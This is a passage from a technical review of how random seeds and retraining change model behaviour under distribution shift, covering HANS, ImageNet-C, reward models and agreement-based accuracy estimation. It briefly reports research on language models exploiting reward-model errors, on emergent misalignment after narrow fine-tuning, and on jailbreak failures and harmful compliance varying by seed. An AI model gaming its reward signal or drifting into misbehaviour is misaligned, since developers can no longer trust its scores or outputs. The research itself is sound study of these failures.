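| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
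| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Every model failed on passives, so choosing between the candidates would not help there. The choice matters a great deal on swapped subjects and objects, although even the best model got a third of the pairs wrong. The in-distribution scores alone gave no reason to prefer the best model.

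Accuracy on the subcategories where the shortcut works is a necessary check, because a model could raise its score on the misleading pairs just by answering "entailment" less often. It would then lose accuracy where entailment is correct. The results for conjunctions hint at this, with accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does follow ranging from 72% to 92%.

Such different models can have the same test score because MNLI contains few examples on which the shortcut fails. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) counts the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and finds 2,139 labelled entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction. Predicting entailment for these pairs is therefore right 90% of the time, and only 241 of some 392,000 training pairs are counterexamples. If the test set has the same proportions,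 it contains about six counterexamples, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores at most about 0.06 percentage points lower than one that never does, which is much less than the random variation between the models.

D'Amour and colleagues interpret this variation as a symptom of underspecification. To reduce it, McCoy and colleagues propose using models with stronger built-in preferences or training data that cover more constructions. But better average performance does not necessarily make scores more consistent across seeds. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and training against them. With ordinary training, a BERT model scored 84.6 ± 0.2% on MNLI and 9.5 ± 9.8% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading. The new method raised the HANS score to 54.3%, but the spread over three seeds was ±18.9 points.

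### Changing the pretraining seed

Those 100 models all shared one pretrained network, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would make them vary more. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger, 340-million-parameter BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. The 100 resulting models were 83.4% to 84.4% accurate on the standard test set. The models were also tested on challenge sets, including HANS and a suite of altered MNLI pairs, some with spelling errors and some with irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true".

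The F statistic is the ratio of the variance between the five pretrained versions to the variance among fine-tuning runs of the same version. It should be near 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect. It was about 5 for HANS and 25 for one version of the spelling test. It was also 20 on a second standard test set where all the models were within one percentage point of one another, so a high ratio does not mean that the differences are large. On most of the challenge sets, however, the spread was much wider.

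The pretraining seed also affected how strongly models linked gender with profession. On the sentence-similarity test for this stereotype, D'Amour and colleagues correlated each model's gender gaps with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models that all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary task. On a second task, which tested whether models could work out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. That range is about as wide as the one earlier work had found across different types of model, 0.31 to 0.55. A model could do well on either task without a strong stereotype, as the rank correlations between ordinary performance and stereotyping were only 0.21 and 0.08.

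Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they report that models built on the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same adversarial prompts, while models from separate pretraining runs on the same data differ noticeably more. A pool made only by repeating the fine-tuning may therefore miss much of the variation that repeating the full pipeline can produce.

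### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar cameras

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million other images. The BiT runs used three ways of setting the new layers' starting weights, so they differed in slightly more than the seed. They tested the models on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the ImageNet test photographs. The figures below are for the strongest level of corruption.

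| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. The larger network, trained on more data, was far more accurate on every test, but the choice of seed still mattered. Its copies varied more than ResNet-50's on the contrast and ObjectNet tests.

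Some retrained models were better than others on ObjectNet, though not by much. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether this small spread could be chance with a permutation test that redistributed the errors at random between the models. The observed spread was larger than almost all of the reshuffled ones, with p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p below 0.001 for BiT. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, random reshuffling often produced as much variation as they had observed (p = 0.20 and 0.47).

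Medical models behaved similarly. The team fine-tuned a model for retinal photographs ten times from different starting weights, using images from four types of camera, and tested the results on a fifth type. AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a healthy one, varied more between the ten models on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that allowed for this difference still gave p = 0.007. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual frequency of disease) on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic that treats everyone above a fixed risk would therefore treat different numbers of patients depending on which of the two models it used.

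In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. These changes should barely affect the predictions of a model that relies only on a patient's physiology. Two networks that differed only in their seed both changed their predictions, one much more than the other, and they mostly reversed decisions about different patients or at different times. An average score could hide these differences, because mistakes about different patients cancel out when only totals are compared.

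### How much disagreement comes from lower accuracy

Image classifiers also disagree more when the test data shifts. The average disagreement rate between two copies of ResNet-50 rose from 16.0% on ImageNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet, and for BiT it rose from 6.4% to 25.3%. But accuracy also fell sharply, which raises disagreement by itself.

One can use the figures D'Amour and colleagues report to divide disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues did, or by the disagreement expected if the models' errors were independent. For two models of accuracy a, that expected disagreement is roughly 1 − a² when there are many classes.

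| | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | BiT, ImageNet | BiT, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 24.1% | 74.1% | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| Disagreement rate | 16.0% | 50.9% | 6.4% | 25.3% |
| Disagreement divided by error rate | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Disagreement expected from independent errors | 42% | 93% | 26% | 73% |
| Observed share of that expected disagreement | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

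The ratio of disagreement to error rate changes very little between ImageNet and ObjectNet. If ResNet-50's ratio had stayed at its ImageNet value, disagreement would have reached 49.2% on ObjectNet, which accounts for 95% of the rise. For BiT the figure is 84%. The fall in accuracy explains less of the rise when disagreement is compared with the level expected from independent errors. If disagreement had stayed at the same share of that level, the fall in accuracy would explain only 55% of the rise for ResNet-50 and 62% for BiT. By this measure the copies did become less alike, partly because two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong classes. Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike, so it would leave that part out.

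The mix of classes also accounts for part of the increase. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and the disagreement rates on ImageNet photographs from those classes were already 24.5% and 9.4%. On comparable classes, disagreement for ResNet-50 therefore roughly doubled rather than tripled.

Whichever correction is used, the disagreement hardly affects the choice of a model. Two ResNet-50 copies give different answers on half of the ObjectNet photographs and fail on different images, but the standard deviation of their accuracies is only 0.2 percentage points. On HANS, by contrast, much of the disagreement comes from one model being right where the other is wrong.

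### Separating real differences from test-set noise

A permutation test can show that the differences between models are unlikely to be chance, but not how large the real ones are. Jordan derived an estimator for this. Suppose many models from one pipeline take a test of n inputs. Let err_S(h) be the share of inputs that model h gets wrong, and let pᵢ be the share of models that get input i wrong. The estimated variance of the models' true error rates is

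σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · [Var(err_S(h)) − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

where the variance is taken over the models and the sum runs over the inputs. The accuracy spread is the square root, σ̂.

The sum is the variance that the test scores would have if each model's result on each input were an independent toss of a biased coin. Any variance above this means that errors are correlated across inputs. A model that gets one input right is then more likely than its rivals to get others right too, which is what makes it a better model. The factor n/(n − 1) corrects a small bias, and Jordan proves that the estimate is then right on average over random test sets.

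Suppose a test has 10,000 images, and the models all agree on 9,000 of them but split evenly between right and wrong on each of the other 1,000. If each model's result on those 1,000 images were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of accuracy across models would be √(1,000 × 0.25)/10,000, or 0.16 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 0.20 points, the accuracy spread is √(0.20² − 0.16²), or about 0.12 points. If it is 0.16, there is no evidence of a real difference between the models, even though the best and worst of 50 would be about 0.7 points apart.

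For 1,000 small ResNets trained on ImageNet, the observed standard deviation on the standard test set was 0.118 points and the corrected one 0.034. Jordan applied the same correction to four other sets:

| Test set | Contents | Accuracy spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard test photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, chosen to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
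| ImageNet-R | Artistic and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.257 |

Even the largest of these spreads is much smaller than the spread on HANS. Each HANS subcategory has 1,000 pairs, so chance alone cannot produce a standard deviation above 1.6 points. Chance therefore explains almost none of the 17-point spread that McCoy and colleagues observed on swapped subjects and objects.

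In-distribution scores can also vary widely between retrained models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test scores was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one, or 0.21 and 2.08 after correction. Picking the runs that did best on the validation set raised the smaller model's test accuracy by only 0.09 points over the average, but trying many seeds and keeping the best is worthwhile for the larger model because its training sometimes goes badly wrong.

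For two-class tasks, the noise in a test score can be estimated without retraining. If the models are calibrated as a group, so that inputs which 70% of them label positive are positive 70% of the time, the noise has a variance of about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. This formula predicted the variance very closely in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. It gives a quick estimate of how large a gap between two in-distribution scores could be due to luck, but calibration may fail after a distribution shift.

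The seed also doesn't reliably identify what makes one run better than another. Jordan changed a single starting weight of a CIFAR-10 network by 0.1% and trained it for 128 epochs with the same seed. Its predictions differed from the original network's on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. A good result therefore belongs to a particular set of trained weights, and rerunning its seed on other hardware may not reproduce it.

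### Seed variation in fine-tuned language models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small and old by the standards of 2026. Studies of newer language models use fewer seeds, often only three, because each run takes more compute. They also find that some behaviours hardly change between runs while others vary widely.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, at similar lengths (132 to 152 words), but the share of questions they never answered in the required form ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy varied more between the seeds than between any of the changes to data or method the study had tested, so the study withdrew five conclusions it had already written down. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take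 about 11 seeds for each method.

Social and safety behaviour also varies between seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one. On average, bias scores varied slightly more than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions with five seeds and tested how often they complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. But fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, so the choice of seed could reduce the damage but not avoid it. Differences in political preferences were smaller. *How Does Post-Training Shape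 LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models in five ways and reports typical deviations between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076 in how often a model agreed with one party's positions.

Models with the same overall score can differ on parts of a test. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconstruct sequences of physical events, includes two versions of one model that differ only in their preference-training seed. Both scored 57.2% overall, but on four-event sequences one scored 57% and the other 55%. With another training method, models from two seeds scored 35.0% and 41.5% on four-event sequences, but both scored 14.5% on six-event ones.

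These last differences may not be real. A gap of 6.5 points is 13 answers out of 200. If exactly one of the two models was right on, say, 60 of the questions, chance alone would produce gaps with a standard deviation of √60, or about 8 answers. Thirteen is less than twice that, and it was the largest gap among several comparisons. The same caution applies to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), which reports results for a model fine-tuned with five seeds on standard language tasks. It describes a variance of 12.8 squared percentage points on COPA, a set of two-choice questions about causes and effects, as high sensitivity to the seed. But COPA's validation set has only 100 questions. For a model that errs on a quarter of them, Jordan's formula gives a noise variance of 0.25/200, or 12.5 squared percentage points, so the result could be almost entirely noise. The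 study also found no seed that did best across tasks, as one would expect if seeds are interchangeable labels.

Other results suggest that retraining often changes very little. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds under 96 configurations and tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and one condition in ten had a gap above 0.16. Gaps tended to be larger on phenomena the models had learned less well. But the scale deliberately compresses differences near and below 50% accuracy, where most of the variation on HANS occurred.

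Retraining does not always produce a good candidate. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well without this side effect, and found no strong examples. If the training pipeline cannot produce such a run, a challenge set can only confirm that all the candidates share the fault.

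### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses and is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers use it to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. Either use changes the data, because developers then apply the reward model to responses selected for their high scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models' in-distribution accuracies had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on two tasks, summarising posts and answering as a helpful assistant. Models that shared a pretraining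 seed with the model making the choice also rated the responses it chose more highly than models with other pretraining seeds did. This gap remained in the largest models tested.

Training a language model against one reward model made the reward models disagree more about its responses, especially when the training did little to keep the language model close to its original behaviour. Reward models are therefore difficult to test with any fixed challenge set, because the language model learns to exploit the particular errors of whichever one the developer chooses, and a test written in advance may not contain those errors. All the reward models shared some errors, so combining several did not remove them. For instance, language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short.

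Raw differences in reward can exaggerate how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models that shared one frozen language model and differed only in the final scoring layer. Their scores for the same responses had an average variance above 4 on every dataset. But as Eisenstein and colleagues explain, the usual training method depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every response to a given prompt changes no preference, although it would show up as variance between models. A better measure is how often two reward models rank the same pair of responses differently, or choose a different best response.

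On benchmarks with labelled preferences, retraining again changes some scores more than others. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained a reward model with five seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, which covers several kinds of request. The overall score varied by about 0.011, but the score on one subset that depends on subtle differences between responses varied by 0.072. Even a stable score would not be enough to choose a reward model for training a language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but not sufficient for choosing one for training. It recommends that developers copy the training recipe of a high-scoring model instead of using the model itself. Retraining introduces new random variation, so the resulting model needs to be tested again.

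### The limits of challenge sets

A challenge set measures only the behaviour it was built to test. D'Amour and colleagues compared the 100 BERT models' scores on HANS with their scores on 11 other challenge sets for the same task. The rank correlations were between about −0.1 and 0.2, even though some of those sets also involve words that the two sentences share. The only high correlations, up to 0.8, were between versions of one test that used different genres of text. Choosing a model by its HANS score would therefore be close to choosing at random for how well it handles spelling errors or negation.

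The pattern is similar for images. Across Jordan's 1,000 networks, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many drawings. No other pair of the five test sets exceeded 1%, and the figure for ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet was 0.1%. Noise partly explains these low figures. On the standard ImageNet test set, only (0.034/0.118)², or 8%, of the variance between networks is real, so accuracy on it could not predict accuracy on the other sets well. Real differences are much larger on the shifted sets, and the weak correlations between those sets suggest that recognising drawings well has little to do with recognising objects in odd positions.

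The best of ten candidates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Based on Jordan's figures, choosing the best of ten on ImageNet-Sketch would improve accuracy on new drawings by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The expected gain is about 0.1 points on ImageNet-R and about 0.01 on ObjectNet. Among models with different designs and training data, accuracy on one kind of image often predicts accuracy on another, but a pool of retrained copies lacks most of the variation that produces this trend.

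Labels are another constraint. The templates used to write the sentences in HANS also determine the correct answers, but a doctor has to label photographs from a new hospital. The number of inputs required depends on how much the candidates differ in accuracy. If exactly one of two models is right on a share q of the inputs, and their true accuracies differ by g, then a random sample needs roughly 4q/g² inputs before the gap is twice its standard error. With q = 20%, a gap of 17 points takes about 28 inputs, while a gap of one point takes 8,000. Only the inputs on which the models disagree need labels, but the tester still has to collect all of them. Contrastive sets avoid some of the labeling, since a tester can check that an irrelevant edit leaves the output unchanged without knowing the right output. A model can pass this check and still be wrong both times.

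Theory also gives reason to doubt that any fixed test could rank candidates for every shift. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer is random and never trained, in the limit of very many units and examples. Two such networks with different random first layers have the same in-distribution error. But for either one, there is a small, constant change to the inputs that greatly increases its error (about threefold in their example) and barely affects the other's. Which network is better therefore depends on the direction in which the data shift.

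## What agreement between models reveals about accuracy under shift

Labels for a new data source are often expensive, so several researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from how often models agree on unlabelled inputs, which are cheap. These estimates can be very good, and the reasons they work also explain why frequent disagreement may not be grounds for preferring one candidate over another.

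### Disagreement as an estimate of error

If two models each err on a share ε of inputs, their disagreement rate can lie anywhere between 0, if they make identical errors, and 2ε, if they never err on the same input. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that for two runs of the same pipeline it is usually close to ε. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged over 100 models:

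| What differs between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The relation also captured small changes in error when they varied the networks' width, depth and batch size.

In real data, the runs' disagreement and error match only in total over all inputs. On many inputs the runs disagree more often than they err, and on many others they err more often than they disagree. This does not fit one possible explanation for the match, that every run gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones, because disagreement would then equal error on each input separately.

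Jiang and colleagues explain the balance by the calibration of the pool as a whole: of the images that 70% of the runs classify as cats, 70% really are cats, and likewise for every other class and share. With two classes, consider all the inputs for which a share q of the runs predicts class 0. Two random runs give different answers with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

By calibration, a share q of these inputs belongs to class 0, where a random run errs with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q belong to class 1, where it errs with probability q. The expected error is therefore also 2q(1 − q). The correct label has the same distribution as the prediction of one more run, so a run differs from the correct label as often as it differs from another run.

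The theorem is about averages over many runs, and it is not fully understood why a single pair of runs usually comes so close to equality. The equality also fails for some pools, even in-distribution. McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI test examples but were wrong on about 16%. They shared too many errors for their votes to be calibrated.

### Hard inputs or different strategies?

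Even when the equality holds, it does not show how many different strategies a pool contains. Suppose two large pools perform a two-class task with equally common classes, and every model in both pools is right on the same 80% of inputs. On the remaining 20%, the models in the first pool guess independently. In the second pool, half the models use a cue that is always right on those inputs, and the other half use one that is always wrong.

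| | Models that guess | Models that follow two cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10% | 10% |
| Average disagreement rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy of individual models | All about 90% | Half 100%, half 80% |

Both pools are calibrated, but the choice of model matters only in the second. The theorem even applies to a single calibrated network that samples its answers from its own probabilities. Two such samples disagree as often as the network is wrong.

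Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, describe the average disagreement rate as the error that the pool as a whole predicts for itself. This rate combines the ambiguity of the inputs with uncertainty about which model to trust. On in-distribution data, ambiguity usually dominates, so disagreement mainly measures how hard the data are.

Hard inputs also become more common after many shifts. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score based on class probabilities, and attributes much of the accuracy lost after a shift to a larger share of high-scoring images. It distinguishes misleading cues that occur with several classes from those that point to one wrong class, such as a sea background that suggests a ship. Ensembling helps with the first kind, presumably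 because those cues lead different models to different answers. A cue that points to one wrong class can lead every model to the same wrong answer, which increases error without increasing disagreement.

The passive sentences in HANS are an extreme case. The BERT models averaged 1% accuracy on them, so two models could disagree on at most about 2% of these examples on average, even though the models were wrong on 99%.

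The method therefore depends on the pool remaining calibrated after the shift. Kirsch and Gal object that checking this requires the labels the method is meant to avoid. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration was worse on the shifted data, and it worsened as the networks disagreed more. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theorem does not explain. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the critique. In their own tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, pretrained networks roughly satisfied the equality on all but three combinations of training and test style.

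### Agreement-on-the-line

A more flexible method compares agreement before and after the shift. It builds on accuracy-on-the-line, a pattern that Miller and colleagues found in many image benchmarks. Plotting each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy gives points close to a straight line. The fit is better after a probit transform, which replaces a share p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point with a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

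Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(acc_new(A)) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_in(A)) + b,

Φ⁻¹(agr_new(A, B)) = a · Φ⁻¹(agr_in(A, B)) + b.

Here acc is accuracy, agr is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer (one minus the disagreement rate), and "in" and "new" mean in-distribution and shifted data. The second equation needs no labels, so a tester can fit a and b to the agreement of many pairs of models, then put each model's in-distribution accuracy into the first equation.

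fMoW is a set of satellite images in which the test images come from other years and regions. Its agreement line has a = 0.954 and b = −0.121, so a model that is 60% accurate in-distribution has an estimated accuracy under shift of Φ(0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121), or 54.8%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%.

Baek and colleagues tested the method on networks with many architectures, usually more than 150 networks per shift. In the table, R² is the share of the variance that a line accounts for. The last column gives the average error of a refined version of the method.

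| Shifted data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Slopes (accuracy, agreement) | Estimation error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.84, 0.86 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.95, 0.97 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with simulated snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.76, 0.77 | 1.3 |
| fMoW, satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.3 |
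| iWildCam, wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.70, 0.41 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.37, 0.38 | 5.5 |

The disagreement rate, used directly as an estimate of the error, was off by 9.0 points on fMoW and 6.0 on CIFAR-10.1. The lines also matched when the models being compared had different architectures or were checkpoints from one training run, cases where Jiang and colleagues' equality does not apply. The slopes generally did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

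Camelyon17 is the clearest exception. Networks with the same in-distribution accuracy differed widely in accuracy at the new hospital, so neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. A tester can check the agreement line without any labels and take a poor fit as a sign that in-distribution accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy under shift.

The refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others after the shift. Subtracting the second equation from the average of the first over two models gives

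½[Φ⁻¹(acc_new(A)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_new(B))] = Φ⁻¹(agr_new(A, B)) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(acc_in(A)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_in(B))] − Φ⁻¹(agr_in(A, B))}.

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without labels from the new source. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and with three or more models, a least-squares fit gives an estimate for each model.

This refinement is risky for choosing among candidate models. If all candidates have the same in-distribution accuracy and agree equally often on the test set, the estimates rank them only by how often each agrees with the others after the shift. If nine candidates follow a misleading cue and the tenth follows the right one, the tenth agrees least with the rest, so the method ranks it last.

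### Which random choices make fine-tuned models disagree

Most of the networks in those collections had trained for many epochs on the task itself. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and train it only briefly on their own task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether the method still works when every candidate comes from the same foundation model.

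The paper's main image experiment used a frozen CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and trained only a new linear readout. In one pool, the readouts started from different random weights. In the second, they saw the same examples in different orders, and in the third, they trained on different random tenths of the data. Runs within each pool trained for different lengths of time, which gave the range of accuracies needed to fit a line.

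The models' accuracies lay on the same line whichever source of randomness the paper used, but their agreement rates did not. The agreement line matched the accuracy line when the models had different starting weights. When they were trained on different data orders or subsets, they agreed almost as often after the shift as before it, so the method wrongly predicts that accuracy will barely fall.

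The paper reports similar tests on the language models GPT-2 and OPT, this time with all their weights updated. The models were trained to answer questions about one set of texts, then tested on questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. Models trained on MNLI were also tested on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. The errors below are relative to the true score, so an error of 14.6% on a true accuracy of 50% is 7.3 percentage points.

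| What differs between the runs | CIFAR-10-C (CLIP) | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the readout | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The proposed explanation is that light fine-tuning leaves the models' errors correlated. Agreement falls along with accuracy only if the models make different errors on the shifted data. Models that stay close to the same pretrained weights may instead revert to the same pretrained behaviour.

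The paper gives no theory of why random starting weights help, but the linear networks discussed earlier suggest one. Training doesn't change a readout's weights along directions in which the training data never vary. If runs differ only in the order or subset of the examples, those weights are the same in every run. Different starting weights make the readouts respond differently once the shifted data vary along those directions.

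Other results fit the idea that the amount of training matters. For ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, all three sources of randomness produced matching lines. All three also worked for GPT-2 models that generated their answers word by word, which the paper attributes to the large number of possible outputs. Random starting weights were not best in every test. With only a readout trained on GPT-2's features, different data subsets gave a slightly lower error on SNLI than random starting weights did (5.3% against 5.9%). With all of CLIP's weights fine-tuned, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 29% even with random starting weights, and 70% with different data orders.

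How much a pool's models disagree after a shift depends partly on which random choices the developer varied. The CLIP pools differed in how often their models agreed, but the relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after the shift was the same in all of them. The pool with more disagreement gave better accuracy estimates, but it did not necessarily contain a better model to deploy.

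### Where the estimates fail

The broadest recent test is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For the method based on agreement, the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the datasets.

| Shifted data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
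| CIFAR-10-C | 0.991 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 0.473 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.162 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 |

On the last two datasets, picking the model with the highest predicted accuracy would tend to be worse than picking at random. The high correlations are also weak evidence of how well a method ranks retrained copies of the same architecture. The CIFAR-10 collection, for instance, contains 19 architectures with three seeds each, so a method can rank its models well by distinguishing good architectures from bad ones.

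Yu and colleagues blame spurious correlations (patterns that predict the label in training but not after the shift) for the failures on subgroups. In CelebA's training data, blond hair mostly occurs with women, and models confidently misclassify blond men. To check this explanation, they made subgroups from the individual object classes of another dataset, which has no such pattern. The correlation they measured there was between 0.68 and 0.92. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) also found that the result depended on whether there was a spurious correlation. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without one, but with one, both followed a curved, moon-like shape and agreement was higher than accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high.

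*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) similarly criticizes methods based on agreement or confidence for relying only on evidence from the models under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased after the shift. The paper therefore adds guidance from a separate foundation model.

The fit of the agreement line can show when its accuracy estimates are unreliable, but only if the tester sets a strict standard. In the foundation-model study, the line for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise had an R² of 0.85, which may look respectable, but the estimates were off by 66%. For ImageNet images distorted as if through frosted glass, R² was 0.87 and the error was 74%, compared with only 16% for a rival method based on the models' confidence. The study excluded such cases from its main comparison by requiring an R² above 0.95.

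Even when the overall fit is excellent, the pattern can fail on part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets where this happens. They found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which higher in-distribution accuracy predicted lower accuracy after the shift. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT IMES article about the work, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy got wrong, separating these from examples that are simply hard to classify.

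The choice of benchmarks may also make the lines look more universal than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets show a line because they do not change the spurious correlations that would do harm. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated* (2022) reports cases, on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets, in which models with better in-distribution accuracy did worse on the shifted data. Given all these patterns, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) concludes that validation data from another distribution are not, in general, reliable for choosing a model.

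### Choosing between candidates with equal test scores

On a tight line, candidates with equal in-distribution accuracy also have nearly equal accuracy after the shift, whether the line slopes up or down and however often the candidates disagree. For example, the accuracy line for CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected test set, has a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. Models that are 90.0% and 90.5% accurate in-distribution should therefore be 75.7% and 76.4% accurate on the new images. In a pool of retrained copies, even the half-point difference in in-distribution accuracy may be mostly noise.

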